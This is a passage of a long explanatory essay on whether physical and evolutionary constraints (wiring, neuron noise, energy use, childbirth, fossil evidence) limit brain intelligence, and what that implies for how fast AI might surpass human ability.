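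Large brains therefore have more specialised areas, with many connections inside each area and few between them. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, told Fox that this specialisation is a way of coping with the wiring problem and doesn't show that a brain is smarter. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* (2003) reaches a compatible conclusion. Based on how wiring, delay and energy use grow with size, it argues that brains probably sacrifice some computing power to limit their volume and energy use.

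### Smaller cells and thinner fibres

Primates avoid part of this problem because their neurons hardly grow as their brains get larger. An owl monkey's brain has twice the mass of a marmoset's and roughly twice as many neurons, whereas a rodent brain that doubles in mass gains only 60 percent more neurons. By Fox's figures, a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human one would weigh 45 kilograms instead of 1.4.

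Still smaller neurons would pack more densely and exchange signals sooner, but they would be noisier. Neurons produce their signals with ion channels, tiny protein valves that let charged atoms through the cell membrane. Random heat vibrations can flip a channel open or shut. A stiffer channel would be more reliable but would take more energy to operate, so neurons use large numbers of unreliable channels, whose errors mostly cancel out. A thin axon is noisier because it has room for only a few channels, so their errors cancel out less.

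Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. At that size, a single ion channel opening by accident can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

Other models give somewhat different thresholds. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (2007) finds that axons wider than 500 nanometres conduct reliably, while *Modelling the Effects of Electrical Coupling between Unmyelinated Axons of Brainstem Neurons* finds that signals may start or fail at random in axons narrower than 100 nanometres. Shrinking the rest of the cell also causes problems. In the model of *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal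 information encoding* (2013), compartments less than 5 micrometres across fired spontaneously more than 10 times per second and had too little room for the mitochondria needed to power those signals.

Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns as more resources go into a brain. Another of Fox's sources, the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth, pointed out that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, though their brains look nothing alike. Fox suggests that evolution may have arrived at an optimal blueprint. But all these animals use neurons, and evolution has had to work with the same kinds of parts for half a billion years. The similarity is some evidence that the layout is good for neurons, but we can't infer from it what engineers could build from other parts.

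### Where the energy goes

A brain could also do more if its neurons fired more often, but every signal takes energy. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) estimates that a neuron uses roughly 10⁻¹⁰ joules to fire an electrical pulse, or spike, and that passing a signal across one synapse takes roughly 10⁻¹⁴ joules. If 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses are each active once a second, the spikes and the synapses use 10 watts each, and the total of 20 watts is the brain's entire supply. In a related calculation, an average of more than 3.1 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the brain normally consumes.

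The rough budget leaves out upkeep. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), at least half of the brain's energy goes on maintaining the voltages across cell membranes, without which neurons could not fire. The budget's figure for synapses still agrees well with a separate estimate. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) estimates that a synapse in the primate cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses about 200,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, per second. At 10⁻¹⁹ joules per molecule, that is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per second.

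The same paper estimates that synapses use most of the energy of the cortex, often 90 percent or more. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, divided the cortex's energy use by function rather than location. They defined computation as roughly the work a neuron does to combine its inputs, and counted spikes, among other things, as communication. They estimated that the cortex uses only 0.2 watts for computation and over 20 times as much for long-distance communication. In the version they published in 2021, they lowered the estimate for computation to 0.1 watts and put communication at 35 times that amount.

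Computer chips also use far more energy to move data than to compute with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. The brain avoids much of this traffic because a synapse stores the strength of a connection where the brain uses it.

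In a review, Jamadar (2025) calls the brain remarkably energy-efficient for its computational power. How close it comes to the physical limit depends on what counts as computation. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) calculated that a neuron, judged by the overall transformation it performs on its signals, uses more than 100 million times the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows. They attributed 99.998 percent of the energy used to communication within the neuron, and predicted that one aspect of the remaining computation operates close to the limit.

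### Cannell's argument

Jacob Cannell, a writer on the forum LessWrong, made the most ambitious case for the brain's efficiency in his essay *Brain Efficiency*. He was responding to a view he attributes to Yudkowsky, that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell reasoned that if this were true, chips could improve by about another six orders of magnitude after matching the brain. This would take perhaps two decades at the pace of the time, or much less if AI systems did the work. If the brain is already near the limit, chips that match it will have little room left to improve.

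His argument depends on the claim that a synapse stores the strength of a connection, multiplies each incoming signal by that strength, and adjusts it as the brain learns. He takes the multiplication to be about as precise as 8-bit arithmetic. A synapse is an analogue device that represents a number by the size of a flow of charged particles. A flow of N particles fluctuates at random by about the square root of N, so 100,000 particles give around 300 distinguishable levels, slightly more than the 256 that 8 bits can represent. At the low voltages neurons use, moving that many particles takes about 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

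Cannell estimated that the whole brain needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt for its synapses and about 1 watt to send signals along its wiring. He put the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, so he concluded that it was within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

He considered the brain's speed and size efficient too. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second, and an equivalent device running at a million cycles per second would use around 10 kilowatts. The brain is perhaps ten times wider than its components require, but shrinking it that much at the same power would leave only a hundredth of the surface to release the heat. Without active cooling, the smaller brain would reach about 1,180 kelvin.

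The table compares three estimates of the minimum energy a synaptic signal could need. The last column is based on an assumed energy of 10⁻¹⁴ joules for a real signal.

| What the signal has to accomplish | Least energy in joules | Real cost as a multiple of this |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | about 3 million |
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally, erasing both | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 200,000 |
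| Multiply with 8-bit precision in an analogue device | 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10 |

Yudkowsky and Cannell can therefore start from the same measurement of the brain and arrive at six orders of magnitude and one, respectively, because they disagree about which task and what kind of machine should be the standard.

### The prize and the objections

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by the essay but could not judge the physics, so in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* he offered to reward serious engagement with the technical claims, whichever side turned out to be right. Over 100 comments followed. In July 2023 four critics received $150 each, some of it from Cannell himself. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel reported that he had earlier given a talk on Cannell's perspective but was now "much more skeptical", though he still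 thought many of the points about design trade-offs were sensible.

One of the winners, who writes as DaemonicSigil, had objected in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that no physical law requires a machine to multiply in analogue form. Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy only for erasing bits, so a digital multiplication could in principle use thousands of times less energy. Cannell had also argued that reliable switching takes about 50 times Landauer's minimum. DaemonicSigil replied that a machine needs this extra energy to hold a bit securely but can recover most of it afterwards.

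Cannell answered that brains and the computers people know how to build do not recover it, but he agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". This is a large concession, because a limit on conventional designs, unlike a thermodynamic limit, lasts only until someone makes an unconventional design work. But he was arguing mainly about how fast AI could improve in the near future, and the limits of conventional chips are the relevant ones for that.

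The longest dispute was over wires. Cannell treated a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which gives off heat when it passes a bit to the next. He calculated a minimum of about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, close to what the wires in real chips use. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained in physics, argued in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that there is no minimum energy needed to move a bit. He gave the example of the Earth, which carries all its stored data around the Sun using roughly zero energy.

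Byrnes had another explanation for the heat. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both. The energy a wire loses grows with the square of the voltage, so wires lose roughly a million times more energy than they need to. Engineers have ideas for closing this gap, such as microscopic voltage converters or switches that work at about 1 millivolt. Some of these have worked in the laboratory, but Byrnes did not expect them in commercial chips soon.

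Another winner, spxtr, tested Cannell's figure on an ordinary coaxial cable 100 metres long. The cable turns about nine-tenths of the signal's power into heat, but it can carry so many bits that the loss is only about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times below the minimum Cannell claimed. Cannell later regretted calling his limit fundamental, but maintained that wires can beat it only by being much bulkier or slower, which matters in a crowded chip or skull.

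Physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed for Carlsmith's report also doubted that brains come close to thermodynamic limits. David Wolpert said that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon, and he expected this to be very far from the theoretical limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel said that nerves sending the signal to kick a leg burn far more energy than the few bits in the message require. Both accepted that some biological processes are very efficient. Wolpert's example was the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins.

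Judging by their public arguments, I think the critics were right about thermodynamics, but they did not show that anyone could build a much better brain out of neurons.

Their examples were cables, light, superconductors and switches that nobody has yet mass-produced. Evolution could not have used any of these, so the trade-offs Fox described are still the best evidence that the brain is hard to improve with its own materials.

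### Whether machines have to be efficient

Even if Cannell was right about everything, his conclusion would matter less if builders of AI could simply use more energy. One critic in the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* imagined an AI system that performed like a human brain but used 1,000 times the power, and pointed out that its electricity would still cost less than the local minimum wage. The system would draw 20 kilowatts, which would cost three dollars an hour at an assumed price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

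Cannell largely agreed, but noted that the supply of electricity limits how many such systems can run. By his figure the world produces less than 5 terawatts, enough for at most 250 million of them if they used all of it. He made an exception for robots, which have to carry their power supply. He also agreed that chip supply was a much tighter constraint than power at the time.

Evolution had strong reasons to save energy, because an animal has to find food for its brain every day and carry the brain around. A company can accept a system that uses a thousand times as much energy as a brain would for the same work, if the work is worth more than the electricity bill.

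### What 100 megawatts can buy

Efficiency is the amount of useful computation per joule. Total capability also depends on how many joules a system uses and what it does with the computation. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as

100,000,000 ÷ 20 = 5,000,000 brains.

The data centre uses five million times as much power as a brain, but that does not make it five million times as intelligent as a person, because chips may need more power than a brain to do the same work. Cannell estimated that, if engineers knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could run brain-sized models on 2021 chips using 1 kilowatt or less each. The data centre could run 100,000 such models at 1 kilowatt each, or 5,000 at the critic's figure of 20 kilowatts each, but only if it had suitable software.

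Extra hardware also does not automatically make one mind faster. Cannell calculated that a single graphics chip of 2021 could do arithmetic about as fast as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the brain's memory. Engineers would need about 1,000 chips to hold one brain-sized model. Those chips could run 1,000 copies at about human speed, but not one copy at 1,000 times human speed.

Even a data centre that matched five million brains would at first be a crowd of human-level minds, which might not achieve what one exceptional mind could. Engineers could instead put the computation into a single larger system. How much cleverer that system would be depends on how ability grows with computation, which cannot be inferred from its power consumption. If every tenfold increase in computation added the same increment of ability, a factor of five million would add 6.7 increments. Each increment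 might be as small as the difference between two ordinary people or as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a physicist.

Signal delays would limit such a system less than they limit a brain. The fastest axons carry a signal about 10 centimetres in a thousandth of a second. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in that time, so signals could cross a machine the size of a warehouse faster than they cross a brain.

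### What an efficient brain would rule out

If the brain is close to the best conventional computer for its power, then inefficiency in the brain is not a reason to expect a sudden leap at the human level. Cannell drew this conclusion and expected slow progress without a sharp jump in ability, which would leave many chances to test whether AI systems were safe. He rejected the scenario in which an AI slightly smarter than its makers rewrites its own code and becomes orders of magnitude more capable overnight on the same machines.

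That further step needs a claim about software, for which the evidence is weaker, as Cannell acknowledged. His best example was vision. People recognise complex scenes in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps of neural processing, and he doubted that any circuit could do the job in many fewer. But he exempted tasks such as multiplying large numbers, at which the brain is inefficient, and he left out the methods people learn for doing science, where superhuman AI would matter most. People also differ greatly in scientific ability although their brains use about the same power, so even if the brain is efficient, 20 watts can support more than typical human intelligence.

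The forecast of a slow climb also assumes that human-level AI will arrive only when chips are nearly as efficient as brains. If it arrives on hardware that uses 1,000 times as much power as a brain, engineers will still have a thousandfold improvement to make before they reach even the brain's efficiency, and the brain is proof that this improvement is possible.

Even if the brain is efficient, superhuman machines are possible, and they might require little change in design, since a superhuman system might be a larger version of a human-level one. But surpassing human intelligence would not be easy at the same power with the same kinds of parts. Much of the improvement would have to come from more energy and hardware, so progress from human-level to superhuman systems would be fast only if builders could add these quickly and turn them into greater ability.

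## How energy, childbirth and the workings of evolution limited the human brain

Even a brain that makes the best possible use of 20 watts could do more with 30. Natural selection could have given humans larger brains and the appetite to feed them, and the argument from evolution depends on why it didn't. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned this kind of question into a test for any proposal to enhance the human body or mind. They call it the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would improve us, why haven't we already evolved that way?

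Evolution has produced organs far more complex than anything engineers have built. If a simple drug could make everyone cleverer without any drawback, we would expect the body to make something like it already, so the drug probably has a drawback that nobody has noticed. Anyone who proposes such a drug should be able to explain why the change never evolved and why that reason no longer counts. Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of acceptable answer, which they call changed trade-offs, value discordance and evolutionary restrictions.

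### The three answers, for brains and for machines

A trade-off changes when people live in conditions unlike those their ancestors evolved in. Hunter-gatherers were often short of food, so a person whose brain used more energy could have starved in a lean year. Most people in rich countries can now eat more, and surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too big for the birth canal. Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that a treatment that moderately increased brain growth before birth, or slightly prolonged it in infancy, would pass the test. Stimulants that replace sleep don't pass so easily, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

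Value discordance arises because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, while people care about many other things. Most people consider contraception an improvement, for example, even though it reduces reproduction. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, so selection would not have favoured a talent for calculus. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) therefore suggests that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve people's ability at formal mathematics, though they might leave less brain area for processing smells or visual motion.

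Evolutionary restrictions are things that natural selection cannot do, however useful they would be. Cells build with proteins, in water, using weak chemical forces, so animals were unlikely to evolve anything like a silicon chip. Selection also cannot favor a change that is harmful now because it would lead to a benefit later. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the appendix. Our ancestors would probably have been better off without one, but a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so each small step towards losing it made things worse. Selection can also be slow. By their figures, a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes about 230,000 years to spread from one in ten thousand copies of the gene to half of them.

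All three answers apply more strongly to a machine. It runs on electricity, no mother has to give birth to it, its developers can train it directly on mathematics, and they can use materials that cells cannot make. But Bostrom and Sandberg's answers mostly concern small adjustments to a system that already works. As they point out, fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads is much easier than designing a car from scratch. People who build an AI system have to design it from scratch, and being free of the brain's limits doesn't show them how. Answering the challenge can therefore only remove an objection to superhuman machines.

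Bostrom and Sandberg also warn that a trait may have failed to evolve for more than one sufficient reason. Perhaps food and childbirth would each have been enough to stop brains from growing, but larger brains might still have been useless.

### What a brain costs to run and to grow

The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's body mass but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. At 20 watts it needs roughly 410 kilocalories a day, about the energy in 100 grams of sugar. That much is easy to get with a modern food supply, but hard for an animal to find in a drought. The brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together use 70 percent of the body's energy at rest, so an animal with a larger brain must either eat more or use less energy elsewhere. Bostrom and Sandberg note that bats that hunt in uncluttered surroundings, where flight takes a lot of energy but little thought, have relatively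 small brains.

The brain uses a much larger share of the body's energy in children than in adults. Bostrom and Sandberg put its share of a newborn's metabolism at 60 percent. Kuzawa and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used existing brain scans to estimate how much glucose the brain consumes from birth to adulthood. They found that its share of the body's energy peaks in childhood rather than at birth. At the peak, the brain uses the equivalent of about 65 percent of the energy the body uses at rest and more than 40 percent of the energy a child needs in a day.

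Kuzawa and colleagues also compared the brain's glucose use with children's growth. Children's bodies grow most slowly at about the age when the brain's demand is highest, and growth speeds up again as that demand falls. We would expect this pattern if brain and body compete for the same food, although the correlation doesn't prove that they do. If Kuzawa and colleagues are right, a larger brain not only requires more food but also slows a child's growth. A child who grows slowly depends on adults for longer and runs a greater risk of dying before having children.

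*The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis* (Aiello and Wheeler, 1995) proposes that our ancestors could fuel brains three times the size of an ape's because they used less energy on digestion. Like the brain, the gut uses a lot of energy, and the human gut is only about 60 percent as large as Aiello and Wheeler would expect in a primate of our size. A richer diet, with more meat, would have allowed the gut to shrink, freeing energy for the brain without raising the body's total energy use.

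Later tests gave mixed results. *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) compared 100 species of mammals and found no sign that larger-brained species have smaller guts, after correcting for fat-free body mass. It did find that larger-brained mammals tend to carry less fat. Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred some lines of guppies for large brains and others for small ones. After two generations, the brains differed by about 9 percent relative to body size. The large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring, and the large-brained females did better on a test of telling quantities apart.

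The guppy experiment found both a benefit and a drawback of larger brains in the same animals. The breeders could easily make the brains larger, and the larger brains helped with at least one task. But the larger-brained fish had fewer young, so natural selection would not necessarily have favoured them. Guppies are very different from people, though, and nobody can run the experiment on humans.

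The body's total energy budget grew during human evolution, although the hypothesis also assumes that it stayed fixed. Allowing for body size, people use more energy per day than other apes, mostly because their resting metabolism is higher. They also carry more fat as a reserve for food shortages. Kraft and colleagues (2021) argue that human ways of getting food take a lot of energy but bring in even more per hour. This strategy is risky, since a hunter can easily come home with nothing, and they think it was possible only because people shared food and divided the work. On this account, our ancestors fueled larger brains by getting more energy from food as well as by using less for other purposes.

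Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons in human evolution*, tried to calculate how large a brain an ape's diet could support. They estimated that a brain needs about 6 kilocalories per day for every billion neurons, or just over 500 for the 86 billion in a human brain. A primate that lives on raw food can eat for only so many hours a day, and a bigger body needs more of them, so a great ape cannot have both a huge body and a great many neurons. In their model, an animal with a human's body and brain would have to eat for more than nine hours a day on a raw ape diet. They suggested that *Homo erectus*, an ancestor that appeared nearly two million years ago, escaped this limit by cooking, which makes food quicker to eat and easier to digest.

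The weak point in the calculation is its estimate of how much food an ape can get in an hour. Using a similar model, Cornélio and colleagues found in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016) that the number of neurons an animal could sustain depended much more on how efficiently it forages than on its body size. They also found no jump in fossil brain size when evidence of fire appears. So the limit that Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated applies to an animal that feeds as a gorilla does. Energy could have held brains back, but a change in behaviour could have raised the limit.

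Energy from parents may also allow a species to evolve larger brains. The biologist Robert Martin noticed that among mammals, brain size and resting metabolism grow with body size at the same rate, and proposed that the energy a mother can pass to her embryo limits the brain size of a species. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* reports several tests that contradict this proposal. In a large sample of mammals, a mother's metabolic rate did not predict the size of her newborn's brain. Birds did not fit either. Chicks that can feed themselves have larger brains at hatching than helpless chicks do, but end up with smaller ones relative to their bodies. The paper instead proposes that brain size depends on all the energy parents provide, including food after birth or hatching. Human children are an extreme case, because adults feed them for well over a decade.

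### The obstetrical dilemma

The other limit that writers on AI often cite is the birth canal. Walking upright favoured a compact pelvis, while larger brains needed a wider opening. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn described this problem in 1960 and called it the obstetrical dilemma. He proposed that human mothers solve it by giving birth at a much earlier stage of the baby's development, while its head still fits. This would explain why human babies are so helpless. The biologist Adolf Portmann estimated that human pregnancy would have to last 18 to 21 months for a newborn to match the mental development of a newborn chimpanzee.

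Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, challenged almost every part of this story. ("Altricial" means helpless at birth.) Human pregnancies look short only relative to the size of the adult brain. They last 37 days longer than expected for a primate of our body size. Human newborns also have larger brains than any other newborn ape, 47 percent larger than a gorilla's, so human mothers seem to invest more before birth rather than less.

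Dunsworth and colleagues then checked whether wide hips make walking harder. Most studies had found no difference in the energy men and women use to walk and run, even though women have wider hips. The old argument treated the pelvis as a simple lever, so that the muscles at the side of the hip must work harder when the hip joints are farther apart. But measurements of 15 people showed that the width of the pelvis did not predict the length of the lever those muscles actually work against.

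Dunsworth and colleagues also calculated how much wider the pelvis would have to be for humans to be born with as large a share of their adult brain size as chimpanzees. That share is about 40 percent in chimpanzees and less than 30 percent in humans. To reach 40 percent, a human newborn would need a brain of 640 cubic centimetres (cc) instead of 350 to 400. They estimated that this would make the head less than 3 centimetres wider, and a pelvis wider by that amount is within the existing variation among women. The increase is small because the width of a sphere grows with the cube root of its volume, so a brain with 60 percent more volume is only about 17 percent wider.

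One hypothesis is that the mother's metabolism, rather than her pelvis, sets the time of birth. The fetus needs more energy as it grows. According to this hypothesis, the mother approaches the most she can sustain late in pregnancy, about 2.1 times her normal resting rate, and labour begins when the fetus needs more energy than she can supply. If so, energy limited the size of the newborn's brain as well as the adult's.

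This account is also disputed. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, pointed out that the ceiling of 2.1 came from a single study of 12 British women. They collected 12 studies covering 303 women from eight countries. The average rate exceeded 2.1 in four of the studies, and across all 12 it rose towards birth without levelling off. They also calculated that a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kilograms at 40 weeks to reach the threshold, far more than a typical baby. Mothers can carry twins, and they spend more energy on breastfeeding than on pregnancy, so one ordinary fetus is unlikely to exhaust their capacity.

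### Where the dispute over childbirth stands

Research since 2023 has weakened Washburn's explanation but not the idea that the pelvis is a compromise. Few specialists now think that evolution cut human pregnancy short. Grunstra and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, accept that human pregnancy is a normal length for an ape of our size, but argue that the fetus still has to fit through the birth canal. Researchers now ask what keeps the canal from getting wider.

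The energy cost of walking is unlikely to have kept the human birth canal from growing wider. Stansfield, Egner and colleagues (2026), in *Did energy costs of walking limit the evolution of a larger human birth canal?*, simulated walking with pelves up to 20 percent wider or narrower than normal. With the widest pelvis, the muscles at the side of the hip used about 10 percent more energy, as the lever argument predicts. But other muscles did less work, so the cost to the whole body rose by only about 1 percent. *Testing the limits*, which modelled hips 20 to 40 percent wider, likewise found that the added cost was no larger than the ordinary variation between people. Stansfield and colleagues do not rule out that wide hips were a disadvantage because they tired the hip muscles, rather than because they raised the total energy cost.

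A better candidate is the pelvic floor, the sheet of muscle that closes the bottom of the pelvis. In an animal that stands upright, it has to hold up the organs and, during pregnancy, the fetus. Xu, Kun and colleagues (2025), in *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form*, measured the pelvis in scans of 31,115 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database, and compared the measurements with genes and medical records. Women with narrower birth canals had a higher risk of obstructed labour and emergency caesareans, while those with wider canals had a higher risk of incontinence and of prolapse, in which organs slip down out of place. The evidence on walking was mixed. People with wider canals reported walking a little more slowly and had more arthritis of the hip, but they had less back pain.

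Xu and colleagues found no link between the shape of the pelvis and the length of pregnancy. They found that genes for a wide head tend to occur with genes for a wide birth canal, so the two have probably evolved together. All of their associations are modest, but small differences in risk can add up over thousands of generations. The people in the scans were aged 40 to 80 and of white British ancestry.

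Fossils support a similar conclusion. Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, reconstructed two unusually complete Neanderthal pelves and compared them with ours. The two species differ in the parts of the pelvis that matter for walking, but the birth canal is much the same in size and in how it differs between the sexes. The researchers infer that for several hundred thousand years the main conflict has been between giving birth and supporting the pelvic floor.

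*Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) measured newborn heads and the opening of the birth canal in 29 primate species. Humans have the tightest fit among the apes, but several monkeys and bushbabies have a tighter one. In squirrel monkeys, the head has almost twice the area of the opening. The mothers can give birth because their ligaments relax and their hip bones temporarily dislocate during labour, which doubles the opening, and because the baby comes out face first. In one captive colony, though, 16 percent of the infants were stillborn. Evolution can evidently favour a larger head despite a tight birth canal if the newborn gains enough from it, even though some infants die as a result.

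The metabolic account still has support. *An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy*, a review, treats the mother's energy as a limit alongside the pelvis. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* argues that mothers reach their maximum energy use during breastfeeding, and that this became a constraint only after brains had grown a good deal.

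The timing of brain growth matters more to the argument about intelligence than how this dispute is resolved. A newborn's brain of 400 cc grows to about 1,300 cc, so roughly 70 percent of the growth happens after birth, when the pelvis no longer restricts it. A narrow birth canal therefore limits the adult brain only if growth after birth cannot make up the difference. Neanderthals show that it can to some extent. An infant skeleton from Mezmaiskaya Cave in Russia suggests that their newborns had brains about the size of ours, yet Neanderthal adults had larger brains on average because their brains grew faster in early childhood. The remaining constraint is the need to feed and protect a child while its brain grows. The birth canal is therefore a weaker part of the evolutionary argument than its popularity suggests, and energy is a stronger part.

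### Rising cost or vanishing benefit

The evidence so far shows that brains place heavy demands on the body. The argument from evolution still needs the premise that brains stopped growing because of these demands, and not because further growth had stopped being useful. If extra brain had become useless, removing the demands would gain nothing.

Stated like that, the premise is a choice between two explanations, but in the simplest model of natural selection they are connected. Let B(s) be the benefit of a brain of size s, measured in surviving offspring, and C(s) its cost in the same unit. Selection favours a slightly larger brain as long as the added benefit exceeds the added cost, and growth stops at the size s* where the two are equal:

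B′(s*) = C′(s*)

where the dash means the change caused by a small increase in size. Brain tissue always uses energy, so C′(s*) is greater than zero, and B′(s*) must be too. In other words, if human brain size settled at this balance, more brain was still helping when growth stopped, by just as much as it cost. If selection had not yet reached the balance, more brain was helping by more than it cost.

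This supports the evolutionary argument, but the equation gives only the slope at one point, not how quickly the benefit fades beyond it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drawbacks of another 100 cc of brain would have reduced an early human's number of offspring by 2 percent, and the benefits would have raised it by 2 percent. If each further 100 cc brings half the benefit of the one before, then even with no drawbacks, enlarging the brain could raise the number of offspring by at most 4 percent in total. If each brings 95 percent of the benefit of the one before, the limit is 40 percent. Both cases fit the same observed brain size and the same drawbacks, so better measurements of the drawbacks could not tell them apart.

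The balance can also change abruptly. *Humans are not unique*, a review of difficult births among mammals, discusses a "cliff-edge" model of newborn size, in which bigger babies survive better until they are too big to fit through the birth canal. Selection keeps the average size close to that limit, so some births always go wrong. Under a limit like this, a trait can stop growing while its benefit is still rising strongly. But the model concerns the survival of newborns, so inferring a benefit of intelligence from it would be a stretch.

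Some theories explain why the benefit of greater intelligence might have kept rising. Nelson's sceptical essay *The Obstetrical Dilemma* (2016) describes a model by Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd in which babies with larger brains have to be born less developed, helpless babies need cleverer parents, and cleverer parents need larger brains. Nelson objects that, in the same model, an early ancestor with a 365 cc brain would have been about as likely to evolve towards longer pregnancies and small brains as towards shorter pregnancies and large ones. Piantadosi and Kidd claimed only that the runaway process is logically possible.

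### What fossil brains can tell us

Skulls preserve the volume of the brain but very little of its organisation. The volumes below for *Sahelanthropus*, Neanderthals and living humans come from Nelson, and the rest are commonly cited values.

| Species | When it lived | Brain volume in cc |
|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | about 7 million years ago | about 365 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 2.9 million years ago | about 450 |
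| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million to about 100,000 years ago | about 550 to 1,250 |
| *Homo naledi* | about 300,000 years ago | 465 to 610 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | about 100,000 to 60,000 years ago | about 420 |
| Neanderthals | about 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,435 on average |
| Living humans | today | about 1,300 on average |

The long rise in brain size suggests that for most of this time the benefits of a larger brain outweighed its drawbacks. Püschel and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that brains grew gradually within individual species, and faster in the more recent ones. That looks like steady selection for larger brains, though it could reflect shrinking drawbacks as well as continuing benefits. Better foraging, food sharing and perhaps cooking made it easier to supply a large brain with energy.

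The small-brained species show that the rise in brain size was not inevitable. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa at about the time our own species appeared, with a brain less than half the size of ours. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. If it descended from *Homo erectus*, as many researchers think, its brain shrank there. Large animals often become smaller on islands, where food is limited, so this would be a case in which the benefits of a big brain did not justify the energy it used. Other researchers think the species descended from an ancestor that already had a small brain, in which case it would not be evidence of this.

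Neanderthal brains were on average about 10 percent larger than ours, even though Neanderthals had a similar birth canal and no farming or surgery. A somewhat larger brain was therefore possible. If it had brought great advantages, we might expect our own ancestors to have evolved one too, or Neanderthals to have left signs of superior intelligence, and neither is apparent. Nelson suggests that the organisation and folding of the brain may matter more than its size. But Neanderthals also had heavier bodies, which usually come with larger brains, so the extra volume may not have been available for thinking. The comparison is some evidence that a modest increase in volume brings little benefit, but it does not show what a different kind of increase would bring.

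Human brains may even have shrunk. DeSilva and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls and dated the decline to the last 3,000 years. They suggested that people had begun to rely on knowledge stored in society, for example in writing, and on decisions made in groups, so each person needed less brain. They compared people to ants, whose colonies also divide up mental work.

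Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalyzed the same data and found no decline. More than half of the skulls came from roughly the last century, and few dated from around the supposed turning point. They concluded that human brain size has not changed in 30,000 years and probably not in 300,000. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that brains have shrunk and that the open questions are when and why. Other researchers link a decline to the warmer climate after the last ice age or to smaller bodies.

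If the decline is real, DeSilva's explanation would make it a clear example of falling benefit, with the brain shrinking because culture did some of its work. If poor diets among early farmers were responsible, the brain would instead have shrunk because it had become harder to sustain. If Villmoare and Grabowski are right, the brain's volume stayed the same for a very long period while tools, art and trade developed enormously. That stability could mean that the benefits and drawbacks of a larger brain were in balance, or that improvements in what people could do no longer depended on having more brain. The fossil evidence is not enough to choose between these readings, and the argument about recent shrinkage should carry little weight either way.

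Together, studies of living children, breeding experiments and comparisons between species provide strong evidence that the drawbacks of larger brains helped to stop brain growth. The evidence about the benefits is poor, because biologists can measure what a brain consumes much more easily than what a larger one would have achieved.

### When a vanishing benefit would matter for machines

Even if more brain had stopped helping, the consequences for AI would depend on what had gone wrong with the extra brain.

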